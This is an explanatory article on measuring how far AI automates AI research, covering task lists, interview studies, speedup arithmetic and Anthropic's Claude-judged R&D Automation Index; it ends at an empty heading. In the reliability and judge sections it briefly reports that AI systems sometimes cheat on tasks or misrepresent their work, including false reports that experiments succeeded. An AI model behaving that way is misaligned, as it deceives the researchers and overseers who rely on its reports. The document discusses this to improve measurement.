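# Which parts of AI research can be automated: activities, time shares and speedup estimates

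## What it means to split AI research into activities

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the work of building and improving AI systems, including research into making them safe and secure. People used to do all of this work, but AI companies now give a growing share of it to their own models, mostly in the form of agents. Agents are AI systems that use tools, such as a code editor or a computing cluster, to carry out multi-step work. It is hard to judge from outside the companies how much this speeds up research, and not much easier from inside, because agents help much more with some activities than with others. An agent may take minutes to write a program that would have taken a researcher an afternoon, but be of little use in helping the team decide whether the program was worth writing.

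One way to deal with the unevenness is to split AI research into activities such as coding, monitoring runs or choosing ideas. The next steps are to find out how much of researchers' time each activity takes, judge how much faster each one goes with AI, and combine the answers into a single figure.

### One small project

Language models rely on a mechanism called attention, which compares each word in a text with the other words. A text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Sparse attention methods reduce that number by comparing each word with only some of the others. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) presented eight researchers with a sparse attention project as an example of their work. The project was to replace the attention in an existing model with a sparse version, train the model a little further, and measure how well it performs.

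Such a project starts from an idea, in this case a guess that one particular shortcut will save a lot of computing and lose little accuracy. Somebody picked that guess over a dozen others, probably after reading what other groups had tried. The researcher then writes the code, which means finding the part of the program that handles attention, replacing it, loading the existing model's weights (the numbers it learned in its original training) and fixing whatever breaks. The training run takes some hours or days, during which the altered model processes text on a cluster of specialised chips and its weights adjust to the new arrangement.

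Someone has to watch each training run and restart it or change a setting if a machine fails or the error starts to rise instead of falling. For a small job, this may take only an occasional glance at a graph. Large runs are trickier, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring them as relying on rules of thumb and interventions on the fly. Once the run ends, the researcher analyses the results to check whether the new model scores as well as the old one, whether it is really cheaper, and whether a gap of half a point could be chance. The team can then drop the idea, try another pattern of sparsity, or run a test at larger scale using far more computing power. Unless the team drops the whole line of work, the cycle begins again.

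One of Owen's interviewees said that "research goes in cycles". Chan and colleagues divide the cycle into four stages: coming up with ideas, designing experiments (which includes coding), running them and analysing the results. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has six: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The exact boundaries don't matter much as long as each hour is counted exactly once. Communication is easy to leave out because it produces neither code nor results, but researchers spend time on it.

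A new flagship model draws on many such projects. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers design improvements, write evaluations to judge how well models perform, build the infrastructure to test the improvements at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the most successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can delay the others.

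### Who does the work

Research scientists usually choose the questions and design the experiments. Research engineers write the code that implements those experiments and make it run fast enough to be affordable. Infrastructure staff maintain the machines. Epoch AI puts three kinds of work under "run": watching training runs in progress, keeping large clusters working and in use, and keeping the customer-facing service stable. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use a coarser split between engineering (code, infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding what to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next).

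Job titles are a poor guide to how people spend their time. All the researchers Owen interviewed did a good deal of coding and debugging, including those who had moved into planning and management. Counting time by job title would therefore classify much of the engineering as science, which is a good reason to count it by activity.

Time shares also depend on who counts as a researcher. At OpenAI the term covers anyone in the research organisation, including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An average over that whole group will probably show more time spent on operations and coordination, and less on choosing ideas, than an average over scientists alone, and the estimated speedup will change accordingly.

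### Why people want the estimate

AI is unusual among products because a better version can help make the next one. If AI lets researchers find improvements sooner, a better model arrives sooner, and that model may speed the researchers up by more than the last one did. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They write that leading researchers commonly believe AI will transform the world more than all earlier technological revolutions did, and they trace this belief to the feedback loop. A runaway loop of this kind is usually called an "intelligence explosion". The most extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. The company wrote in mid-2026 that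 it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

How strongly AI accelerates its own development depends on how much faster it makes researchers. If it makes them 10% faster, the next model comes out slightly early, and nothing dramatic need follow. If it makes them ten times faster, the effect is much larger, but progress may still speed up less than tenfold because experiments also need computing power.

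So far forecasters have mostly relied on proxies. Epoch AI complains that they extend trend lines for whatever is easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, when they want to know how close AI is to doing AI research. An AI's ability to adjust a small model is weak evidence that it can coordinate five projects at once in a million lines of code. With a list of activities, forecasters can at least see which parts of the job a rising test score is relevant to.

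There are practical reasons too. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Chan and colleagues point out that companies need to know whether human review is keeping up with what AI produces, and that governments have to decide what to make companies report. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) argues that the public needs such information while the world considers slowing AI development.

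### The four inputs

The calculation needs a list of activities, a time share and an activity speedup for each, and a rule for combining the shares and speedups. The time share is the fraction of researchers' working hours the activity takes, and the activity speedup is how many times faster it gets done with AI.

Listing the activities in AI research is difficult because the job keeps changing. Chan and colleagues expect that as AI takes on more of the research cycle, people may spend more of their time verifying that it designed and ran the experiments correctly, which was previously a very small part of the job. Other tasks may disappear. For example, Epoch AI suggests that AI systems might not need memos summarizing key findings if they have other ways of passing results to each other.

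Time shares come from asking people how they spend their time or from tracking them. Measuring the activity speedup requires timing the researcher from start to finish, including the time spent instructing the AI and checking its work, which can be large. If an agent writes a program in two minutes and the researcher then spends an hour reading it, the speedup should be calculated from the full 62 minutes. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT and found that they came back to its output after about a third of requests to have something clarified, checked or revised.

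The simplest way to combine the activities is to add up the hours that remain after the speedups and compare the total with the hours before. This follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part took. It assumes that fast coding cannot make up for slow reviewing, which is sometimes true. Anthropic found that as its staff produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck. Other rules let one activity partly replace another, so a team that can code very quickly can do more coding and need less of something else.

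Economists have long split other jobs into tasks in a similar way, often using O*NET, the US catalogue of jobs. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) uses the smartphone as an example. Making one and getting it to a customer takes design, the manufacture of chips and batteries, assembly, quality control, advertising and transport, and a firm can assign a task like assembly to craft workers, unskilled workers or robots. In this framework, automation means machines or software taking over a task that people used to do. Technology can also create new tasks for people, which affects wages quite differently from automation. Acemoglu and colleagues trace the theory to a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, in which growth comes from shifting lines of production from labour to capital. They credit David Autor and colleagues with the first systematic use of it to study inequality, in 2003. Autor's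 group argued that computers replace people at routine tasks, which can be spelled out as step-by-step instructions, and help them with problem-solving and complex communication.

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applies the method to AI's effect on the whole economy. Two numbers determine the productivity gain: the fraction of tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on those tasks. The working-paper version estimates a gain of at most 0.66% over ten years. That result depends on the estimates of AI's abilities available at the time, and it holds only if AI works by making individual tasks cheaper. The same calculation applies to AI research, with hours in place of costs.

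### Tasks automated, time saved and speedup

Suppose the sparse-attention project takes a researcher 100 hours, 40 of them spent coding, and AI halves the coding time. The project now takes 80 hours, which is 20% less. The researcher works 1.25 times as fast, finishing five projects in the time four used to take.

Now suppose that researchers spend all of the remaining 20 hours of coding time instructing an agent and checking its code, while the agent does every coding task. It would then be true that AI does all of the coding, that it does 40% of the project (measured by how long the tasks used to take), that it saves 20% of the time, and that research goes 1.25 times as fast. The first statement sounds much more impressive than the last, although all four describe the same project.

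Counting tasks can mislead even more. Suppose AI can do six of the project's ten tasks, but those six are short, such as restarting a failed run or tidying a graph, and take only 10 of the 100 hours. The project is "60% automated" by task count, yet even if AI did those six tasks instantly, the speedup would be only 1.11.

The percentage of time saved and the percentage increase in speed are nearly equal when small, but they diverge as they grow. Saving 2% of the time makes work about 1.02 times as fast, so for small changes one can estimate the speedup by multiplying the share of tasks by the average saving. Saving half the time doubles the speed, saving 90% makes work ten times as fast, and saving 95% makes it twenty times as fast. At the high end, the speedup depends almost entirely on the few hours that AI cannot save, so a slight error in estimating those hours can greatly distort the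 result.

The time share also depends on when it is measured. With AI, the researcher spends 20 of the project's 80 hours on coding, or 25%. Treating 25% as the share before AI and then halving it would give a speedup of 1.14 instead of the correct 1.25.

Companies mostly publish shares and volumes, since those are the easiest things to count. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports one such share. If that 26% of the work had once filled 26% of researchers' hours and now took none, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true contribution is presumably smaller, because "leads" suggests that people still do some of that work, though any help AI gives with the other 74% would add to it. OpenAI's August 2026 figure of 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour measures how long agents run, regardless of the value of what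 they produce, so it is not a speedup either.

AI can write 90% of the code without making engineers ten times as productive. In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that the gain in that case would be less than twofold, reasoning that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

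Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the labour speedup through a hypothetical trade. A company gives up AI, and in exchange all its staff work some number of times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. The labour speedup is the number at which the company would be equally happy with or without the trade. It can be far smaller than the number of times longer last week's work would have taken without AI. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's model made more than 800 fixes to reduce one kind of software error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic counts this among the work that would not have happened otherwise, so AI did not save those four years, and the company gained whatever the fixes were worth.

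## What AI researchers said in interviews about their work and its automation

The sparse-attention project comes from *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), one of the first detailed attempts to find out what AI researchers do and how much of it AI could take over. Owen interviewed eight researchers for about an hour each. They had published at leading conferences or had similar experience, and Owen found them through their papers, his professional contacts and referrals. Four had worked on large language models at leading companies or open-source projects. The others studied new model designs, ways of improving models after their main training, or interpretability (how models work internally). Two were graduate students, and two spent more time managing people than doing research.

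Owen asked each of them to describe a typical day, then to say which of their tasks AI might take over in the next five years and why. They spent the longest part of the hour on two test problems, the sparse-attention project and a timing bug in code that runs on graphics chips. Owen wanted to know how much of their time AI would save if it could do work like this. Afterwards he looked for recurring themes in their answers.

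### Quick ideas and slow code

The work the researchers described fell into six kinds: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying what others have done. Owen split some of these further and used what the eight researchers told him to judge how easily AI could automate each part.

| Activity | Examples | Ease of automation | Reason |
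|---|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Choosing a research direction | Harder | Needs deep reasoning and new ideas |
| Detailed planning | Turning an idea into a list of experiments | Unclear | Researchers disagree on how formulaic it is |
| Prototype engineering | Writing a first working version | Easier | Coding assistants were already improving |
| Performance engineering | Making existing code faster or less hungry for memory | Unclear | Mixed views on AI's reasoning and reliability |
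| Debugging | Reproducing an error, finding its cause, fixing it | Easier | Fixes are easy to check, and even simple ones help |
| Organising distributed training | Sharing out chips, scheduling jobs | Unclear | Few of the details appear in published text |
| Monitoring training runs | Reading logs, catching failures | Easier | Often repetitive, though mistakes may be costly |
| Analysing results | Working out whether a hypothesis held up | Harder | Each situation is new, and errors mislead the next step |

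All eight researchers described coding and debugging as important and slow. Six said planning is very important, because a badly chosen topic undermines all the later work, but that it takes little time. AI could therefore take over the tasks that fill most of a researcher's hours while people still make the planning decisions that determine whether the work is worthwhile.

Few of the researchers gave numbers. One, who had once spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention alone, thought that an agent able to carry out well-defined experiments would do 60% of the job. Another estimated that the same kind of work takes "hours or days in a multi-month project". A third guessed that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, if it includes everything that happens after the code first fails.

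The condition in that last guess matters because one activity often happens inside another. A researcher building a prototype might hit an error, form a theory about the cause and run a small experiment to test it. That hour could count as coding, debugging, hypothesis creation or analysis. Owen concluded that there was no clear way to measure how long planning takes, since it overlaps with designing experiments and reading other people's work.

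How much work it took to run experiments also depended heavily on their size. Only two of the eight researchers described running experiments as a substantial job with several parts, and both found it a serious burden. One kept a big spreadsheet of every planned training job and its time slot. Researchers who worked on small experiments hardly mentioned running them.

### Predictions for 2029

Owen's interviewees made forecasts for roughly 2029, and most stressed that they had little confidence in them. Two were extremely optimistic. They expected researchers to describe an experiment in ordinary language and agents to write the code and run it, and one thought the AI might also manage the next big training run. Based on how these two said they spend their time, such agents could do half or more of their current work.

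Two others were pessimistic and expected little beyond better coding assistants for the easier software work. The remaining four were in between, expecting assistants to keep improving and be a real help, but to take over few tasks completely.

One of the sceptics called a productivity gain of 20–50% a very hopeful upper limit for AI that works alongside a person. Even if agents took over half of a researcher's hours and needed no supervision, research would only go twice as fast, so the camps were closer together than the labels "pessimistic" and "extremely optimistic" suggest. The same sceptic thought that AI able to replace a person's labour could speed things up suddenly and by a lot.

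Six of the eight researchers said that AI able to solve one or both of the test problems would make a substantial difference to their work. The two pessimists doubted it because they thought real research depends on harder, more open-ended problems. Owen points out that these two may have expected about as much AI progress as the others but thought it would be less useful.

All eight researchers expected AI to significantly affect implementation, meaning coding and debugging, before other parts of their work, and none expected it to take over creating hypotheses or analyzing results within five years.

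### The obstacles they named

Reliability came up in four interviews, and each time the researcher worried that checking AI's work might use up the time it saved. One interviewee also said that if an agent tests a method from a paper and reports that it failed, the researcher can't tell whether the method is bad or the agent made an error, and so may drop a good idea.

Four people mentioned open-ended planning, such as deciding how to raise a model's score from 75% to 80% when any method is allowed. Three doubted that AI could make good use of very long inputs, such as a company's entire codebase, even if it could accept them. Two named deep reasoning, such as foreseeing how one design decision will affect distant parts of a system. Two named novelty, since a model has little to draw on when a task is unlike anything in its training data. Such tasks include much unglamorous work, because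 papers rarely explain how to keep a large cluster of chips running throughout training.

Half of the researchers who raised reliability or open-ended planning as a problem expected large improvements within five years, as did one of the three who raised long inputs. None of those who raised deep reasoning or novelty expected large improvements in that time.

Other obstacles would remain even if AI became capable enough. Two researchers said they needed to know their own code in detail to understand the results. One of them saw writing new code by hand and keeping track of each decision as part of doing good research, so handing over the coding would save less time than it appeared to. Three researchers thought agents might need so much computing power that companies would prefer to use it for experiments.

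### How the predictions have fared

Less than half of the five years has passed, but the two most optimistic researchers' forecasts already look the most accurate. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites this rise as evidence that AI is rapidly automating its own development.

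The forecast that AI would continue to help only with easy coding was therefore wrong. The 20–50% limit on productivity can't be judged the same way, because it concerned assistants, and researchers now hand whole tasks to agents.

The four researchers in the middle were right that AI would still need a lot of help, but they underestimated how much it would finish alone. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of multi-hour research tasks unaided, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). But OpenAI also found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

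The predicted order has mostly held. OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026. By August, technical help and the monitoring of runs had grown notably, while high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. That fraction is only weak evidence that planning has lagged behind, because decisions take few words to write down and planning takes people little time too, so it would be a small share of the output even if agents did a good deal of it. OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue is better evidence.

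Some signs suggest that AI will be able to do planning before 2029. Chan and Winter's group cite cases in which AI predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed. Google reports that it already uses AI to generate research ideas, to an extent that varies by task.

Reliability is still an obstacle. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, which is worse than the honest mistakes Owen's interviewees had in mind. Code that doesn't compile is much easier for a researcher to catch than a false report that an experiment succeeded. Companies are using agents despite the worry about computing power. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices.

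### Twenty-five more interviews

Field and colleagues held their interviews a year after Owen's study came out, when coding agents were in common use. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. They found seven through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through contacts and recommendations, including recommendations of people likely to disagree. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. The rest came from other technology firms, a startup and nonprofits.

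The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might speed up AI research, what milestones to watch for, how companies would behave and what the risks were. They covered little about daily work, so the study is more useful for understanding the order in which tasks might be automated than how researchers spend their time.

Seventeen of the 25 interviewees described a similar path to automation, in which AI first makes researchers faster, mainly at coding, while people oversee everything. Then it handles parts of a project by itself under human direction, and finally it runs whole research cycles. One company researcher thought a model that is really good at coding is already most of the way to being good at AI research.

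In most accounts, creativity or research taste is the last part of research to be automated. Fifteen interviewees distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them argued that AI can already produce research ideas in bulk but can't tell the good ones from the bad. A PhD student suggested that this might be hard to learn because most ideas are mediocre and a few are very valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical in their training data. Human experts with decades of experience also struggle to spot the exceptions.

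If this is right, "coming up with ideas" is too broad to count as one activity, because AI could soon do half of it well and the other half badly. When Epoch AI drew up its list of research tasks in 2026, it similarly divided the tasks that call for taste more finely than the rest, because people disagree about them.

The interviewees disagreed mainly over whether existing trends in scaling would continue until AI could match human AI researchers. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), a later essay on the interviews, counts 21 people who took a clear position. Twelve of them expected the trends to continue that far. The other nine saw major obstacles, and some thought AI would need a breakthrough in memory, creativity or taste.

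Researchers at companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw obstacles. One exception was a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. He described it as a vast search through the choices that go into training a model, with AI trying one setting after another and learning from the results. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has since built an agent that works in a similar way. It changes the training code, trains a model, keeps or discards the change and starts again. This kind of search suits choices whose effects show up quickly in a score, but it is less obviously suited to the ideas one sceptical PhD student had in mind, which change the direction of the field and can't be recognised in advance.

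Interviewees offered three explanations for the divide between companies and universities: people at the companies have repeatedly seen their models beat expectations, people who believe in the technology are more likely to join a company, and companies need to impress investors. The first would be a reason to give company researchers' forecasts more weight, while the other two would be reasons to give them less. The interviews don't show how much each contributes.

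Even some interviewees who expected AI to do research doubted that this would lead to explosive progress. Sixteen voiced such doubts at some point, but only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Interviewees most often named computing power as the limit, in eleven interviews, followed by data in five. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* addressed the question of explosive progress more directly by asking researchers to imagine a company with 30 AI copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person.

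A few interviewees made forecasts precise enough to check. One company researcher used data from METR, a nonprofit that tracks the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. He assumed that this length doubles every four months and would reach 40 hours, a full working week, after about five more doublings. Counting from the date of the interviews, that would be around spring 2027.

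### How far such small samples go

Interviews are a good way to discover which activities exist. If a quarter of all researchers do a certain kind of work, eight people picked at random will include at least one of them 90% of the time. If only a tenth do it, the chance is 57%, and raising it to 93% takes 25 people. Specialised jobs are therefore easy to miss. Epoch AI's later list has a separate category for keeping the customer-facing service stable, but Owen's does not, perhaps because this wasn't the job of any of the eight people interviewed.

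Interviews are also good for collecting reasons, because the strength of an argument doesn't depend on how many people make it. Only two of the 25 interviewees said that AI's weak point is judging ideas rather than producing them, but this may be the most useful remark in the study because it is specific enough to test, unlike the claim that AI lacks creativity.

The head counts are much less reliable. Two of the eight people were pessimists, but with so small a sample, the share among all researchers could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. For the twelve out of 21 who expected scaling to be enough, the range is about 34% to 78%. Both ranges assume random samples, and neither sample was random. Most of the people Field and colleagues invited did not take part, and the search for papers on self-improvement favoured people who already had views about it. Opinions also varied by employer,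 so a few more academics in the sample could have changed which view had the majority.

The findings are also uncertain because of how the answers were sorted. Field alone grouped the answers into themes, and nobody else checked the groupings. The team used Anthropic's model Claude to classify each interviewee's position on the main questions. The paper therefore makes no claim about what AI researchers in general believe.

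Interviews are weakest at estimating average time shares, which the speedup calculation needs most. Owen's interviewees gave very different figures for the same kind of work. If the share of time spent on coding varies between researchers with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an average over eight researchers would be uncertain by about 21 points in either direction. With an average of 50%, the true share could easily be 40% or 60%. If AI made coding instant, research would go about 1.7 times as fast with a 40% share and 2.5 times as fast with a 60% share. More interviews would narrow the range, but they wouldn't correct for people's poor memory of how they spend their days. Owen suggested recording researchers' screens instead.

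## Task lists for AI research and ratings of how much AI does

Even 33 interviews are not enough to list everything AI researchers do, and the speedup calculation ignores any activity missing from the list. O*NET, the catalogue of job tasks that economists use to study automation in other occupations, is an obvious place to look for a fuller list. Singulariki's *The task explorer*, a searchable version of O*NET, has 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations, or about 21 per occupation. O*NET rates how important each task is to the job, and economists add their own ratings. Under one widely used rubric, 2,702 of the tasks (14%) are directly exposed to language models.

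### Why O*NET is too coarse

The closest O*NET occupation to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". As Epoch AI points out, almost everything an AI engineer does involves software, so this description rules out very little. It covers both fixing a typo in a training script and inventing the attention mechanism. Some of the other 14 tasks, such as adjusting budgets and maintaining networks, have little to do with research.

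A task as broad as "develop solutions" can't get a useful rating. It includes fixing typos, which AI does without help, and inventing new methods as important as the attention mechanism, which few people would trust AI to do unsupervised. An economist who uses O*NET has to give one rating to cover both, which hides the differences that splitting the job into tasks was supposed to reveal. The rating would also be hard to update when a new model came out, because nobody could say which part of the task had changed.

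O*NET's designers had to cover the whole US economy and started long before language models existed, so they had little reason to describe a small, new occupation in detail.

### Epoch AI's list

Epoch AI's alternative is a list of over sixty tasks specific to AI research, grouped into the six categories from "decide" to "communicate". Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho compiled it from earlier studies and brainstorming. They published it in June 2026 as a first attempt, which they hoped AI researchers would correct.

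In the sparse attention project, choosing which shortcut to try would come under "decide", and working out which models to train and compare under "design". Writing the new attention code is "build", training the model is "run", checking whether a half-point gap could be chance is "analyse", and telling the rest of the team is "communicate". Owen's earlier list also had six kinds of work, but one of them, studying what others have done, has no category of its own here.

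Each category has inputs and outputs. "Run", for example, might start with a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) and the software needed to use it, and end with a set of results. One of its three subcategories is monitoring runs, which includes catching problems as they emerge and correcting the run. The runs may be ordinary training, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts) or evaluations. The individual tasks are one level below the subcategories, and only at that level is the list specific enough to rate.

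Epoch AI split a task if AI would plausibly take over parts of it at very different times. For example, when the error in a training run suddenly starts to rise, software can easily notice by comparing two numbers every few seconds. Deciding what to do is harder, because some spikes pass by themselves and going back to an earlier saved copy of the model wastes computing power. AI might be able to notice spikes years before it can decide how to respond, so the rule would make these two separate tasks, since a single rating for "dealing with spikes" would describe neither.

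The rule relies on a forecast of what AI will find hard, so people with different forecasts will draw up different lists. This explains the finer splits for tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves.

Epoch AI decided against organizing the list by the stages of a model's life, which are pre-training on large amounts of text, post-training, and inference (running the finished model). Its reason was that some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, would appear under several stages, and others would fit under none. OpenAI has since used the list to classify what its coding agents produce, so at least one leading company can use the categories.

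### The scale from 0 to 5

Epoch AI rated how much current AI automates each task. The table below applies the rating scale to an imaginary training run that crashes overnight.

| Automation level | Who does the work | What happens after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | People do everything | A researcher reads the logs, finds the faulty chip and restarts the run |
| 1: Marginal | AI is occasionally convenient | The researcher asks a chatbot what an unfamiliar error message means |
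| 2: Assists | AI speeds up parts, and a person drives and reviews everything | AI summarises the logs and suggests causes, which the researcher checks one by one |
| 3: Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction | The researcher has an agent find the fault, then has it write a fix, and decides when to restart |
| 4: Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves | The researcher asks an agent to get the run going again and approves its plan |
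| 5: Autonomous | AI does the task with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the crash and restarts the run while the researcher sleeps |

Up to level 2, the rating rises as AI becomes more useful to a person who still does the work, but from level 3 on, it depends mostly on who makes the decisions. For example, a very capable agent would get only a 3 for restarting runs if the company insisted that people closely direct anything so expensive. The rating could then rise to 4 because the agent improved, or merely because people came to trust it.

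Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective" and suggests that tests inside companies could provide better ones. Companies also have records of who did what, which outsiders can only guess at.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic applied Epoch AI's scale to its own research. A few days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI companies to coordinate on slowing development. Wheatley reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) that the company published three measurements to support such an effort, with methods other companies could copy. The three were the R&D Automation Index, a measure of how agents are overseen and a measure of how computing power is allocated.

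IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including work logs and Slack messages. It then sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. The 378 finest categories average about 40 sampled tasks each, and the other 164 are broader groupings.

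Claude then investigated how people at the company did the work and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

Combining hundreds of ratings into one percentage requires weights, because a category that takes thousands of hours a month should count for more than one that takes ten. Human working time is the natural weight because it makes the result a fraction of hours, like the time shares in the speedup calculation.

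In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 ("collaborates") or above, and none of it was autonomous, so between 64% and 74% was at exactly level 3, where people direct the AI closely and put the pieces together.

Wheatley describes the worry behind these levels as a shift from AI that collaborates to AI that makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. But a level 4 rating doesn't mean that AI makes such decisions. An agent that restarts a crashed run after a one-line request "leads" that task, even though a person chose the experiment. Claude could therefore lead a quarter of the work without choosing any research directions. We would need separate ratings for the "decide" tasks to know whether it chooses them.

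The lack of autonomous work is not very reassuring either. Epoch AI notes that an intelligence explosion could start well before AI research is fully automated, since AI would already be helping researchers a lot. METR (2026) made a similar point in its review of the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report. METR thought the section overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

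The increase from under 1% to 26% in six months looks extremely fast, perhaps partly because the figure counts only work at level 4 or above. If a large group of similar tasks were all just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement in AI would push many of them over the threshold within the same few months. Progress within level 3 doesn't change the figure, however much time it saves.

### Claude as the judge of Claude

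Anthropic has a reason to use a model for this, since people would take a very long time to read the records behind 15,000 tasks and would have to do it again for every update. The drawback is that one Claude model is judging what another Claude model found about work by Claude agents.

A separate judge may catch the investigator's random slips, but it is less likely to catch mistakes that both models tend to make. If both accept an agent's confident summary of its work without checking it, the judge will approve the investigator's error. Much of the written record of an agent's work comes from the agent, and as Chan and colleagues point out, AI systems sometimes misrepresent what they have done. If a researcher spends two hours repairing an agent's code without mentioning it, that work may be less visible in the record than the agent's report that the job was finished.

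The line between levels 3 and 4 matters most because so much of the work is at level 3. If the judge wrongly rated one in ten pieces of level 3 work as level 4 and made no other mistakes, the true share that Claude leads would be about 19%, not 26%. If it also wrongly rated one in ten pieces of level 4 work as level 3, the true share would be about 21%. Equal error rates in both directions don't cancel out because there is far more level 3 work than level 4 work.

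The February result is some evidence against a bias this large. If even a tenth of the work had been at level 3 in February, a judge that rates a tenth of level 3 work too high would have reported more than 1%. At least a tenth probably was at level 3, given how much of Anthropic's code AI already wrote. This argument assumes that the judge and the standard stayed the same, and that the February records were as informative as the August ones. If agents wrote longer reports by August, for example, a judge that takes those reports at face value could have overrated more of the work with the same instructions.

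Outsiders could test the judge directly. According to Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of Anthropic's post, they would need a method that companies share and a check of the judge by a third party or by another company's model. Another company's model would be less likely to miss the same things as Claude, though it might miss similar things if it was trained in similar ways. Anthropic held a workshop in which outside experts looked for flaws in the proposed measurements. It also plans to host independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

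Evaluators could also ask the staff, but their answers may not be a reliable standard. The risk report that METR reviewed relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and broad questions, and because earlier METR research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions. If staff and Claude disagreed about a task, it wouldn't be obvious who was right. Evaluators could settle some of these cases by watching people work on a random sample of tasks and comparing what they saw with the judge's ratings. A few hundred tasks would be enough to detect a bias as large as one in ten.

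### How splitting tasks changes the average

Epoch AI suggests that forecasters might eventually track the fraction of the tasks on its list that AI has automated. A plain count would depend heavily on how the list divides up the work. For example, if AI leads 20 of 60 tasks, its share is 33%. If ten of the other 40 tasks depend on research taste and each is split into three, the list grows to 80 tasks and AI's share falls to 25%, although neither the AI nor the research has changed.

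This problem particularly affects Epoch AI's list because it splits taste tasks finely. If AI is worse at these tasks than at the rest, a plain count will make AI research look less automated than it is. The fine splits are useful for finding out what AI can't yet do, and cause problems only when someone averages across the tasks.

Weighting by hours mostly solves this. If a ten-hour task is split into three tasks that total ten hours and keep the same rating, the weighted share stays the same. But weighting doesn't help when the parts deserve different ratings. Suppose a category called "preparing evaluations" takes 100 hours, with 60 spent on coding, which AI leads, and 40 on choosing what to test, which people direct. Rating the whole category at level 4 would add 100 hours to the work that AI leads, and rating it at level 3 would add none. Splitting the category would add the correct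 60 hours.

Many of these errors will cancel out across 378 categories, unless the judge consistently rounds up or down. Anthropic could measure the effect by having its judge rate individual tasks within some categories. If the share that Claude leads came out at 20% or 32% instead of 26%, the result would depend a good deal on the choice of categories.

Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. If OpenAI built an index from its own records and categories and reported that AI led 35% of the work, it would be hard to tell whether OpenAI had automated more than other companies or had just grouped its tasks differently. A common task list would help, but it would fit each company's work less well than a list made from its own records.

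Sampling from documents also misses work that researchers don't write down, such as thinking about an idea on a long walk or arguing about it over lunch, whereas AI agents record nearly everything they do. A list built from written records will therefore tend to have too few categories for work that people do in their heads, and changing the weights on the existing categories can't make up for the missing ones.

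### Tasks that disappear and tasks that AI creates

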